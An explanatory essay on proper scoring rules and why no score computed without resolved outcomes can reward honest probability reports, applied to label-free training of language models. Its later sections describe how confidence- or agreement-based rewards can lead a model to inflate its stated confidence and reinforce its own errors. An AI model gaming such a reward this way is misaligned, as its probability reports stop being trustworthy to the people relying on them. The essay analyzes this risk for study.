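# Why proper scoring rules cannot penalize hedging without resolved outcomes

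## How do proper scoring rules make hedging costly?

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, as a number between 0 and 1. A weather service makes one when it announces a 70 percent chance of rain, and so does a language model that answers "0.7" when asked whether a bill will pass. A single forecast like this is hard to grade because neither outcome shows whether 0.7 was right. The standard tool for grading forecasts is the scoring rule, a formula that turns the reported probability and the outcome into a number. A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe.

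Meteorologists first devised proper scoring rules to judge weather forecasts. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) describes how their use has since spread. Economists use them to elicit people's beliefs, statisticians fit probability models by minimizing them, and two public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open and Metaculus, grade their users with the two best-known rules, the Brier score and the logarithmic score.

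Proper scoring rules are appealing partly because they discourage hedging, which means reporting a probability closer to 0.5 than one's own belief. A forecaster who believes 0.9 and reports 0.5 can never be badly wrong, but under a strictly proper rule they should expect a worse score than if they had reported 0.9. The expected difference is easy to calculate, though no one can score the forecast until the outcome is known.

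### Two scores, and why honesty is best under both

Let y be the outcome, equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Let p be the probability the forecaster believes and q the probability the forecaster reports. The Brier score is the squared distance between report and outcome, (q − y)². The logarithmic score is −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it does not. Both are losses, so lower is better. (Some authors flip the sign and let higher be better, which changes nothing of substance.)

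Before the outcome arrives, the forecaster can only work out an expected loss. At belief p, the event happens with probability p and fails with probability 1 − p, so a report of q has an expected Brier loss of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term on the right does not depend on the report. The second is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so only the honest report minimizes expected loss. Predd, Seiringer, Lieb and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, work through an example with a belief of 0.6. The honest report has an expected loss of 0.24, and a report of 0.65 has an expected loss of 0.2425. The difference is the second term, 0.05².

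If a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports q, the expected loss under the logarithmic score is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope with respect to q is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), which is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p. The expected loss is therefore lowest when the report equals the belief, and it rises as the report moves away in either direction.

A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. A rule that is merely proper therefore allows ties. A rule that gave every report the same score would be proper but useless. Ties also occur in scores that people use in practice. Taggart and Loveday (2026), in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*, prove that a family of scores from weather forecasting is proper but not strictly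 proper when used to score whole probability distributions. Under these scores, a substantially wrong forecast can have the same expected score as the forecaster's true distribution, so the forecaster has no incentive to misreport but also no incentive to avoid a wrong forecast that ties with the honest one.

Other plausible formulas, such as the absolute loss |q − y|, fail to reward honest reports. For a belief p, the expected absolute loss is p + q(1 − 2p). This is linear in the report q, so the best report is 1 if the belief is above 0.5 and 0 if it is below. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) set this as an exercise. At a belief of 0.6, the honest report has an expected loss of 0.48, compared with 0.40 for a report of 1 and 0.50 for a hedge of 0.5. A rule that discourages hedging therefore doesn't necessarily reward honesty, because it may push forecasters to exaggerate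 instead.

### What a hedge costs

The penalty for hedging is the expected score that a forecaster loses by reporting 0.5 instead of p. For the Brier score, setting q = 0.5 in the formula above gives a penalty of (p − 0.5)² relative to the honest report.

Under the logarithmic score, a report of 0.5 has a loss of ln 2, about 0.693, whatever happens. An honest report of p has an expected loss of −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which information theorists call the entropy of p. The expected penalty for hedging is therefore ln 2 minus the entropy of p. Waghmare and Ziegel apply similar terms to every scoring rule, calling the expected loss of the honest report the rule's entropy and the extra expected loss from any other report its divergence. In these terms, the expected penalties for hedging under the Brier and logarithmic scores are those rules' divergences between a report of 0.5 and a belief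 of p.

For every belief in the table, the hedged report has an expected loss of 0.25 under the Brier score and 0.693 under the logarithmic score.

| Belief p | Brier loss if honest | Brier cost of hedging | Log loss if honest | Log cost of hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.673 | 0.020 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.611 | 0.082 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
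| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.056 | 0.637 |

A forecaster who believes 0.9 but hedges by reporting 0.5 nearly triples the expected Brier loss, from 0.09 to 0.25, and more than doubles the expected log loss. At a belief of 0.6, reporting 0.5 adds only 0.01 to the expected Brier loss and about 0.02 to the expected log loss. The penalty shrinks with the square of the belief's distance from 0.5 (exactly for the Brier score, approximately for the logarithmic score near the middle), so forecasters with weak opinions can hide them with almost no penalty. For the same reason, partial hedging adds little loss. Someone who believes 0.9 and reports 0.8 adds only 0.01 to the expected Brier loss, a sixteenth of the increase from reporting 0.5.

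The two rules also treat caution differently. Under the Brier score, a report that is 0.05 too low has the same expected penalty as one that is 0.05 too high. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) proves that under the logarithmic score, if two forecasts miss the true probability by the same amount, the less confident one has the better expected score. If the true probability is 0.9, a report of 0.85 adds about 0.011 to the expected log loss, and a report of 0.95 adds about 0.021. Honest reporting still gives the best expected score, but a forecaster who will make errors anyway does better under the logarithmic score if those errors are on the cautious side.

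These penalties for hedging are all averages. Suppose the forecaster believes 0.9 and the event does not happen. Under the Brier score, the honest report loses 0.81 and the hedge of 0.5 loses 0.25. Under the logarithmic score, they lose 2.303 and 0.693. The hedge does better on that question, and no strictly proper rule can prevent this, because a rule that favored the honest 0.9 whatever happened would also favor it for someone who believed 0.1.

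The advantage of honesty shows up over many questions, and weaker beliefs require more of them. Suppose a forecaster's probabilities are accurate and the questions are independent. At a belief of 0.9, the honest report scores 0.24 better than the hedge if the event happens and 0.56 worse if it doesn't. Over ten such questions, the hedge has the better total only if four or more of the events fail to happen, and the chance of that is a little over 1 percent. At a belief of 0.6, the honest report scores 0.09 better or 0.11 worse, and the hedge has the better total about 37 percent of the time over ten questions and about 13 percent of the time over a hundred. So an evaluator who wants to detect mild hedging by comparing average scores needs a great many resolved outcomes, even in the favorable case where every question resolves.

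### The older meaning of the word

Complaints about hedging predate the scores designed to address it. In 1950, Glenn Brier of the U.S. Weather Bureau wrote that meteorologists had argued for more than half a century over how to verify forecasts. His paper, *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), noted that a forecaster could choose forecasts for their effect on the score, by "hedging" or "playing the system". That effect is often easier to predict than the weather. Brier wanted a scheme that would "influence the forecaster in no undesirable way", and thought this was possible if forecasters stated probabilities.

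The formula in that paper adds up the squared errors over all the categories of an event, such as rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern score for a yes-or-no question. Brier illustrated it with ten actual forecasts, which scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who could not tell one occasion from another could have scored 0.42 by reporting 0.3 every time. Reporting 0.5 every time would have scored 0.50, the worst of the three. Brier was at least as worried about overconfidence, and warned forecasters that they could not improve their scores by reporting only zeros and ones when their skill did not justify it.

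Two years later, in *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted 1992), the statistician I. J. Good proposed a way to encourage accurate probability estimates and noted its connection with information theory. Later writers trace the logarithmic score to this paper. In 1956 John McCarthy, better known for designing the programming language Lisp, gave the general condition. Waghmare and Ziegel credit him with the first clear statement of properness as statisticians now understand it.

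The meteorologists Allan Murphy and Edward Epstein gave hedging a technical definition in a 1967 note. As Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008) report it in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, a forecaster hedges whenever the forecast differs from the forecaster's true belief, in either direction. Jolliffe and Stephenson therefore count someone who believes 0.6 but reports 1 because the absolute loss rewards it as hedging, though in ordinary speech that person is exaggerating. The narrower meaning, a retreat towards 0.5, covers only one kind of dishonest forecast, and a remedy for it may leave the other kinds untouched or make them worse. Under a strictly proper score, any departure from the forecaster's true belief worsens the expected score, so the meteorologists did not need to distinguish between the kinds.

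A report of 0.5 is a hedge only if the forecaster believes some other probability. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2021) models an expert who must give the probability that a coin will land heads tomorrow. The coin's bias is unknown, and every bias is equally likely at the start. The expert may flip the coin as often as desired today, at a fixed cost per flip, and after seeing k heads in n flips should believe the probability is (k + 1)/(n + 2). With no flips that is 1/2, so an expert who does no work and reports 0.5 is telling the truth. In the paper's terms, this report is accurate but imprecise, since it states the expert's real belief and that belief fits the little evidence available. If the expert instead flips the coin eight times and sees only heads, the belief should be 9/10, and reporting 0.5 would be a hedge.

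The two experts make the same report and lose the same 0.25 under the Brier score whichever way the coin lands, so neither the report nor the outcome shows which one is hedging. They differ in that the first had no better report to make, while the second passed over one with an expected loss of 0.09. A strictly proper rule therefore gives an expert who knows better a reason not to hedge, and an honestly ignorant expert no reason to change the report, but it does not detect hedging. Neyman and colleagues also ask which rules give the expert the most reason to flip the coin in the first place. They find that proper rules differ a good deal in this respect, although all of them reward an honest report of whatever the expert has learned.

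### Where the outcome enters

Proper scoring rules discourage hedging only if forecasts are eventually scored. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (Dawid and Musio, 2014) describes forecasting as a game against Nature with a fixed order of play. The forecaster states a distribution, Nature reveals the value, and the forecaster then receives a penalty that depends on both. The penalty influences what the forecaster reports only because the forecaster expects the later steps to happen.

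Many questions will not be resolved in any useful time. We won't know for decades whether the sea will rise by more than a metre before 2100. Nobody will ever be able to observe whether a war would have broken out if two governments had signed a treaty. In other cases the answer exists today, but the people who would have to check it cannot determine it, as when a model judges whether a very large program contains a security flaw that human reviewers would miss.

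This matters for language models because developers normally train and grade them against ground-truth labels, which are resolved outcomes used as targets. They usually use the logarithmic score, and minimizing it amounts to maximum likelihood, a long-established statistical method for fitting models. Where there are no labels, developers increasingly use label-free supervision, which means training or grading a model by signals computed from model outputs. Such a signal might be how often a model repeats an answer when asked the same question several times, how closely it agrees with another model, or the result of a consistency check, which tests whether answers to logically related questions fit together. These signals are easy to compute and available for any question, but that doesn't show that they can replace the outcome y in a scoring rule.

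What y does is easiest to see in a form that Jolliffe and Stephenson use. They split a score into two curves, S₁(q) for the case where the event happens and S₀(q) for the case where it does not:

S(q, y) = y·S₁(q) + (1 − y)·S₀(q).

For the Brier score, S₁ is (1 − q)² and S₀ is q². For the logarithmic score, they are −ln q and −ln(1 − q). The outcome determines which of the two curves applies. S₁ is lowest at a report of 1 and S₀ at a report of 0, so neither curve alone rewards an honest report. An honest report is best only because the forecaster does not yet know which curve will apply and must weight S₁ by p and S₀ by 1 − p. For the rule to be proper, the weighted slopes must cancel at q = p.

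In training, the outcome y also determines which way a model's answer moves. The slope of the Brier score with respect to the report q is 2(q − y). At a report of 0.5, the slope is −1 if the event happened, which pushes the report up, and +1 if it did not, which pushes the report down equally hard. Over many similar questions, these pushes balance when the report matches the frequency of the event. Without y, the slope can't be computed, so the formula gives no direction in which to move the report from 0.5.

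For all of these scores, the forecaster's belief p enters the expected loss only as the probability that y will equal 1. Removing y from the formula therefore also removes p.

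## Why can no score computed from reports alone reward honest probabilities?

Two forecasters assign probabilities to the same event. One believes the probability is 0.9 and the other believes it is 0.6. An evaluator who will never learn the outcome wants to pay them so that each does best by reporting honestly. The payment can be any function S(q) of the reported probability q, but it cannot depend on the outcome.

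A forecaster who believes the event has a probability of 0.9 expects a report of q to pay 0.9·S(q) + 0.1·S(q), which is S(q). A forecaster who believes 0.6 expects 0.6·S(q) + 0.4·S(q), which is also S(q). Both therefore expect the same payment for any given report. For honesty to be strictly best, the first forecaster must earn more by reporting 0.9 than 0.6, so S(0.9) must be larger than S(0.6). But the second must earn more by reporting 0.6 than 0.9, so S(0.6) must also be larger than S(0.9), which is impossible.

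The same contradiction arises for any two beliefs p and p′, so a score that depends only on the report is never strictly proper. The forecaster's attitude to risk doesn't change this. A cautious forecaster cares about how useful the money is rather than the amount, but its usefulness still depends only on the report.

If an evaluator only requires the score to be proper, other reports may tie with the honest one. Then S(0.9) must be at least as large as S(0.6), and S(0.6) at least as large as S(0.9), so the two are equal. The same holds for every pair of beliefs, so the score must be constant. Waggoner and Chen (2013), in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, note in passing that an evaluator can ask everyone to be truthful and pay them all a fixed amount, which pays the same for honesty as for any other answer. If the payment varies with the report at all, anyone whose honest report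 pays less than another has a reason to give the other one.

### A fixed payment and the cost of effort

A constant score gives forecasters no reason to lie, but it also gives them no reason to do the work that forecasting usually takes. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem with classrooms in mind, where teachers want students to grade each other's work carefully. In the paper's model, a forecaster starts with a prior belief and can make an effort to reach a better informed one. The incentive to make that effort is the expected score from reporting the informed belief minus the expected score from reporting the prior. Under a constant score, the two expected scores are equal, so the incentive is zero.

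In Neyman and colleagues' model, an expert may flip a coin of unknown bias before forecasting tomorrow's flip. Under the Brier score, the expert's expected loss is 0.25 with no flips and about 0.183 after eight, so the eight flips reduce it by about 0.067. Under a fixed payment, the expert gains nothing by flipping, so if a flip costs anything, the expert makes none and reports 0.5. That report is honest, but the evaluator learns nothing about the coin from it.

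### The geometry of proper scores

A theorem about all proper scores leads to the same result and also shows what the outcome contributes. John McCarthy stated a version of it in 1956, and the statistician Leonard Savage gave another in 1971. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (Hendrickson and Buehler, 1971) generalized McCarthy's version. Savage called his own version "figurative", and *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) later made it rigorous.

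A report q pays S(q, 1) if the event happens and S(q, 0) if it does not, so a forecaster who believes the event has probability p expects a payment of p·S(q, 1) + (1 − p)·S(q, 0). For a fixed q, the graph of this expected payment against p is a straight line from S(q, 0) at p = 0 to S(q, 1) at p = 1. Each report has its own line, and the forecaster should choose the report whose line is highest at p.

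*ExpEcon Methods*, Healy's lecture slides for economists, presents the lines as a menu of bets. The menu starts with two bets: $100 if the event happens, or $100 if it does not. Someone who believes the probability is 0.6 values these at $60 and $40 and takes the first, which shows only that their belief is above 0.5. Adding a sure $75 to the menu splits beliefs into three groups, because anyone with a belief between 0.25 and 0.75 does best by taking the sure sum. Each further bet can make the groups narrower. With a suitable bet for every possible belief, the choice reveals the belief exactly. The upper edge of these lines is then a convex curve, one that bends upward, and each line touches it at a single point.

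The theorem says that every strictly proper score works like this menu, and that every such menu gives a strictly proper score. If G(p) is the height of the curve at belief p and G′(p) is its slope there, the payments are

S(q, 1) = G(q) + (1 − q)·G′(q) and S(q, 0) = G(q) − q·G′(q).

Weighting them by p and 1 − p gives the expected payment for a report of q at belief p:

G(q) + G′(q)·(p − q).

This is the tangent to the curve at q. If the report is honest, p equals q and the forecaster's expected payment is G(p). If not, the expected payment is the height of the tangent at p, which is less than G(p) because a strictly convex curve lies above its tangent everywhere except where they touch. Conversely, any proper score produces such a curve, because the upper edge of any family of straight lines is convex. Waghmare and Ziegel state the theorem for losses, so their curve is concave.

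For the Brier score, a convenient payment is 1 minus the loss, which gives the curve G(p) = 1 − p(1 − p). These are the payments for four reports, and what the two forecasters expect from each:

| Report | Payment if the event happens | Payment if it does not | Expected at belief 0.6 | Expected at belief 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
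| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The forecasters rank the reports differently, and each ranks their own honest report highest. This is possible because the lines tilt. The slope of a line, S(q, 1) − S(q, 0), is how much the outcome changes the score, and a forecaster who is more confident in the event gains more from a steep line.

A dishonest report lowers the expected payment by the vertical gap between the curve and the line. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) draw this gap in *Eliciting Probabilities* for someone who believes 0.4 and reports 0.6. With the payments in the table, that person expects 0.4 × 0.84 + 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.72, compared with 0.76 for an honest report of 0.4. Someone who believes p but hedges by reporting 0.5 lowers their expected payment by (p − 0.5)².

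The line for 0.5 is flat because this report scores 0.75 whether or not the event happens. It corresponds to the sure $75 in Healy's menu. Someone who hedges this way under the Brier score chooses a fixed score over a bet they expect to score higher.

If the score cannot depend on the outcome, S(q, 1) equals S(q, 0) for every report q, and every line is flat. Each bet on the menu then pays a fixed sum, so everyone prefers the one that pays the most, whatever they believe. A proper score made only of flat lines must have a curve with zero slope everywhere, so it pays the same sum for every report.

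A flat curve also gives forecasters no incentive to make an effort. New information moves a forecaster's belief left or right along the axis, and the forecaster gains on average from this only if the curve bends upward. Among scores that must stay between 0 and 1, Li and colleagues find that a V-shaped curve with its tip at the prior belief gives the strongest incentive for a single decision to make an effort.

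An evaluator without outcomes might try to give each report q the score that an honest forecaster with belief q would expect to receive. Under the Brier rule, that score is 1 − q(1 − q), which depends only on the report and is highest at 0 and 1. A forecaster who believes 0.6 would score 0.76 by reporting honestly and 1 by claiming certainty. The score matches the forecaster's expected Brier score only if the report is honest, and the formula gives the forecaster no reason to report honestly.

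### Many reports, random payments and question texts

Scoring hundreds of forecasts together, for instance by paying forecasters who use the full range of probabilities, does not solve the problem, because the expected payment for a given set of reports is still the same whatever the forecaster believes. If two forecasters hold different beliefs about even one question, a score that strictly rewarded honesty would have to pay more for each one's set of reports than for the other's, which is impossible. If the score pays for using the full range, a forecaster can write down a hundred well-spread numbers, assign them to the questions at random, and be paid just as much. The evaluator can penalize a set of reports that no coherent forecaster could believe, such as 0.7 for an event and 0.7 for its opposite, but paying more for one coherent set than for another gives some honest forecaster a reason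 to misreport.

Randomizing the score doesn't help either. Suppose the evaluator draws a random number after seeing the report and computes the score from both. If the draw is unrelated to the outcome, the forecaster's expected score is still a function of the report alone. If the draw is related to the outcome, it gives the evaluator evidence about the outcome, so the score no longer depends on reports alone.

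Experimental economists do use random payments to elicit beliefs, but they do so to correct for risk aversion. A risk-averse person will choose Healy's sure $75 for a wider range of beliefs than a risk-neutral person will, so even a proper score can lead risk-averse people to hedge. Experimenters can avoid this by paying in chances of winning a fixed prize.

One version that Healy describes is a list of 100 rows. In row 60, for example, the participant chooses between $8 if the event happens and a 60 percent chance of $8. Someone who thinks the event has a 60 percent chance of happening prefers the bet on the event in the rows before this one and the lottery in the rows after it, so the row where they switch reveals their belief. The experimenter then draws one row at random and pays what the participant chose in it. The draw doesn't depend on the event, but if nobody ever learns whether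 the event happened, the experimenter can't pay participants who chose the bet in the drawn row.

An evaluator who also reads the question can score forecasts about tomorrow's weather differently from forecasts about a war, but two people can hold different beliefs about the same question, so the contradiction returns for each question separately. Reading the question also lets the evaluator form an estimate and compare reports with it. Suppose the estimate is 0.7 and the score is 1 minus the squared difference between the report and 0.7. A forecaster who has good private evidence and believes 0.95 would score 0.9375 for reporting that belief and 1 for reporting 0.7. If the evaluator keeps the estimate secret, the best report is whatever the forecaster expects the estimate to be.

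Such a payment is useful only to the extent that the evaluator already knows something about the answer. It can move a careless forecaster towards a good estimate, but a forecaster who knows more than the evaluator loses money by reporting honestly. An evaluator who knows nothing and settles on 0.5 pays the most for a report of 0.5, which is a hedge. The same holds when the evaluator is a language model that grades forecasts by reading them. If the forecaster adds an argument that the grader can check, the argument may give the grader information about the answer and so make its estimate more useful.

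Adding more forecasters does not solve the problem. Waggoner and Chen prove that no payment rule computed from reports alone can make honesty strictly best in every situation, unless its designer knows how the participants' information is related. Their proof considers one expert among people who know nothing relevant to the question. The others report the same thing whatever the truth is, so the expert's expected payment again depends only on the expert's own report.

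### From forecasters to trained models

Forecasters in these arguments choose the report with the best expected payment. A language model is instead trained by an optimizer, which changes the model's weights in many small steps, using the gradient at each step to find the direction in which the loss falls fastest. The impossibility result needs a different form to apply to training.

Suppose a developer trains a model on ten thousand yes-or-no questions, with a loss computed only from the model's outputs. Consider two cases with the same questions, starting weights and random seed that differ only in which answers are true. For any setting of the weights, the model gives the same outputs in both cases, so the loss and its gradient are also the same. Both runs therefore end with the same model. If that model answers 80 percent of the questions correctly in one case, it answers 20 percent correctly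 when every true answer is reversed.

A loss that depends on the reference answers doesn't have this symmetry. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a training method in which the model gives an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. The reward draws on the theory of proper scoring rules and depends on both whether the answer is correct and how well calibrated the confidence is. If the developer changed the reference answers, the reward and the gradient would change.

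The symmetry shows up clearly in contrast-consistent search, a method that Collin Burns and colleagues proposed for finding out what a language model knows without using labels. It feeds the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and trains a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to assign a probability to each version. If the probe assigns a to "Yes" and b to "No", its loss on that question is

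[a − (1 − b)]² + min(a, b)².

The first term penalizes probabilities that do not add up to 1. The second penalizes answering 0.5 to both.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that a probe can minimize this loss with any set of yes-or-no answers. For example, a probe could track an arbitrary feature of the questions, such as whether the number of letters is even, by assigning 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" when it is and the reverse when it isn't. The probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. Probes that give all the right answers or all the wrong ones also have zero loss. Burns and colleagues decided whether a high output meant true or false by checking whether the probe's accuracy was above 50 percent, which requires labels.

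This proof shows that worthless probes can have a perfect loss, but not that training will find one. Farquhar and colleagues tested whether it does, using the 70-billion-parameter language model Chinchilla and a set of positive and negative film reviews. With ordinary prompts, contrast-consistent search and two other label-free methods classified the reviews well. The researchers then added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent, which is chance level. The two other methods mostly sorted the prompts by the added word. Contrast-consistent search did the same in many of its 50 runs, which differed only in the probe's random starting values, and in some runs it did so with 100 percent accuracy.

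The added words were artificial, but a more natural change had a similar effect. When the prompts included a randomly assigned opinion from a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the tone of the review. In each case the methods picked up the most prominent feature in the activations. With ordinary prompts, that feature happened to be the one the researchers wanted.

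### Why label-free training can still reach true answers

The comparison of two training runs assumed that the true answers could change while the starting weights stayed the same. That assumption is artificial for a pretrained model. If cities and rivers were in different places, the geography pages the model was trained on would have been different, and so would its weights. A label-free loss adds no information about the answers, but the starting weights already contain a good deal of it, and training on that loss may lead the model to use that information in its reports.

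He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, study this effect in reinforcement learning, where training strengthens rewarded behavior. They examine rewards computed from the model's own confidence or from agreement among its answers. They find that all these rewards make the answers the model initially favored even more likely. This improves the model if its initial confidence correlates with correctness and damages it otherwise. In their experiments, performance rose at first and later fell. When it fell depended more on the model's initial knowledge than on engineering choices.

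*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, gives two conditions for this kind of training to be informative. The model must already give good solutions a useful share of its probability, and its confidence must correlate with correctness on the questions used. A reward computed from confidence cannot establish either condition. The survey adds that optimization can increasingly weaken the correlation, so one measured before training may not last. *DE-Venus* (2026), which describes a training framework that includes such rewards, also warns that an overconfident model may reinforce its own errors.

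The impossibility result doesn't cover some methods that use no human labels. For example, He and colleagues list rewards for predicting the next words of existing text. The text supplies the correct continuation, so the reward would change if the text did. The result applies only when nothing in the loss depends on the truth, whoever provided it.

A forecaster who works out the best report under a score that depends only on reports will ignore their own belief. A label-free training run can still produce a more accurate model, as many have. The run may never reach the best possible loss, and where many models share that loss, the starting weights, the optimizer and the data determine which one it approaches. But a confidently wrong model would have had just as low a loss, so a low loss is no evidence that the model is accurate.

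### What honesty without incentives is worth

People often tell the truth when they gain nothing by it. Someone who tells a friend that a restaurant will probably be full usually means it, and most survey respondents have no particular reason to make up their answers. On this view, the impossibility result matters little because an evaluator can ask people for their honest probabilities.

The objection is sound within limits, as a small change to the model of the forecaster shows. Suppose a forecaster who believes p but reports q loses c(q − p)² in utility, perhaps from a bad conscience. Under a fixed payment, any positive c makes the honest report strictly best. This incentive comes from the forecaster's own preferences, which depend on p, and not from the evaluator's formula.

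If the evaluator pays b·q, higher reports earn more, and the best report becomes p + b/(2c), up to a limit of 1. With c = 1 and b = 0.2, everyone inflates their probability by 0.1. With c = 0.1 and the same b, the inflation is 1, so everyone reports certainty. An evaluator who relies on people's honesty should therefore pay them a fixed amount, because a payment that varies with the report alone can only give them a reason to misreport. Even with a fixed payment, an honest forecaster has no financial reason to look for evidence and may truthfully report 0.5.

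A pretrained model may also have something like default honesty. If its stated probabilities match how often it is right, a developer can use them. But this can change once the developer trains the model on a reward that depends on those probabilities. A person's conscience can stay much the same while someone pays them to exaggerate, but a model's tendency to report accurate probabilities is stored in the weights that training changes, so c itself can shrink during training. If higher stated confidence increases the reward and nothing in the reward depends on the truth, each update can weaken that tendency further.

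*Conf-Profile* (2025), which trains a language model to infer facts about users without labels, includes a precaution against this. Its reward gives more weight to high-confidence answers. The confidence comes from a frozen reference model, because the model in training might otherwise learn to inflate its confidence to increase the reward. Freezing the reference keeps the confidence figures from drifting during training, but it also preserves any errors they had at the start.

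## Can a score penalize 0.5 directly, or let the model supply its own labels?

An evaluator can easily penalize a report of 0.5 directly, because doing so doesn't require knowing the outcome. One way is to add a penalty of q(1 − q) for a report of q. The penalty is 0.25 at 0.5, 0.09 at 0.9, and zero at 0 and 1.

Because this penalty depends only on the report, it can't distinguish a hedge from honest uncertainty. A forecaster who reports 0.5 for a fair coin gets a penalty of 0.25, and so does one who believes 0.9 but reports 0.5. A forecaster who is certain of something false gets no penalty. Penalizing only a report of exactly 0.5 achieves even less, because the forecaster can report 0.51.

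The penalty also distorts reports when the outcome is available. If an evaluator adds it to the Brier score, the total is q² + q(1 − q) = q when the event does not happen, and (1 − q)² + q(1 − q) = 1 − q when it does. This is the absolute loss, under which anyone who believes 0.6 does best to report 1. Adding only a fifth of the penalty moves the best report a quarter further from 0.5, from 0.6 to 0.625 and from 0.9 to 1. The forecaster with the fair coin still does best to report 0.5, but the loss for that report is 0.05 higher.

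### Replacing the outcome in the Brier score

Another approach keeps the Brier score but replaces the outcome with an assumed probability. If the evaluator assumes that the event has probability t, a report of q has an average loss of t(1 − t) + (q − t)². This in effect compares the report with the evaluator's own estimate, so the best report is t. If the evaluator gives both outcomes equal weight, t is 0.5 and the hedge scores best.

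A cautious evaluator might instead score each report by whichever outcome is worse for it. A report of 0.9 then loses 0.81, its loss if the event does not happen. A report of 0.5 loses 0.25 either way, and every other report loses more under this rule.

The evaluator can also take the target t from the model. Suppose a model reports 0.6 and the developer freezes that number as the target. The loss is then 0.24 + (q − 0.6)², which has zero slope at q = 0.6, so training leaves the report unchanged. A model that hedges at 0.5 likewise stays at 0.5. If the target instead moves with the report, the loss becomes q(1 − q), which is the direct penalty on 0.5 again. Minimizing this loss pushes a report of 0.6 up towards 1 and a report of 0.4 down towards 0.

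A majority vote is the most popular substitute for resolved outcomes. The model answers the same question many times, and its most common answer becomes the label. If it answers "yes" 60 percent of the time, the majority of 15 answers is "yes" about 79 percent of the time, and the majority of 101 answers is "yes" about 98 percent of the time. With enough samples, a belief of 0.6 turns into a target near 1.

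| In place of the outcome | Brier loss for a report of q | Best report at a belief of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the real outcome, on average) | 0.24 + (q − 0.6)² | 0.6 |
| An assumed probability t | t(1 − t) + (q − t)² | t |
| Equal weights on both outcomes | 0.25 + (q − 0.5)² | 0.5 |
| The worse of the two outcomes | the larger of q² and (1 − q)² | 0.5 |
| The model's own probability, frozen at t | t(1 − t) + (q − t)² | wherever the model already is |
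| The model's own probability, not frozen | q(1 − q) | 0 or 1 |
| The majority of 101 sampled answers | (q − 1)² about 98 percent of the time, otherwise q² | about 0.98 |

Of these substitutes, the vote preserves one useful fact about the belief, the side of 0.5 it falls on, and loses the rest. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise criticizes voting in general for reducing a distribution of answers to the most common one, which may be wrong on hard problems.

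### A loss designed to rule out 0.5

Contrast-consistent search, the label-free probing method that Farquhar and colleagues later criticized, penalizes 0.5 for a good reason. The first term of its loss penalizes probabilities for "Yes" and "No" that don't add up to 1, so a probe that answers 0.5 to everything reduces it to zero. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, added a second term, the square of the smaller probability, to rule this out. The second term doesn't work alone either, because a probe can reduce it to zero by giving both answers a probability of 0.

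| Probability of "Yes" | Probability of "No" | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The loss falls as the probe's output moves away from 0.5, equally in either direction. When the correct probability is 0.6, outputting 0.9 or 0.1 instead cuts the loss from 0.16 to 0.01.

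Burns and colleagues defend the confidence term by citing a second logical requirement, that every statement must be either true or false. The term suits their questions, such as whether cats are mammals, better than it suits forecasts. "It will rain tomorrow" will also turn out true or false, but 0.6 may be the best probability anyone can give today.

The method did find real information. Averaged over five language models and ten datasets, the probes answered 71.2 percent of questions correctly. The models' own answers, adjusted so that both options came up equally often, were right 67.2 percent of the time, and probes trained with labels reached 83.7 percent. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the probe's accuracy on that model rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. These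 figures all measure accuracy, and a probe can be accurate even if its probabilities are far too extreme.

### Confidence and agreement as rewards

In 2025 and 2026, researchers moved from probing models to training them on similar signals. One is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. If a developer replaces the outcome in the logarithmic score with the model's own unfrozen probability, the loss is the entropy of the report. This entropy is highest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1, so minimizing it also penalizes 0.5 directly.

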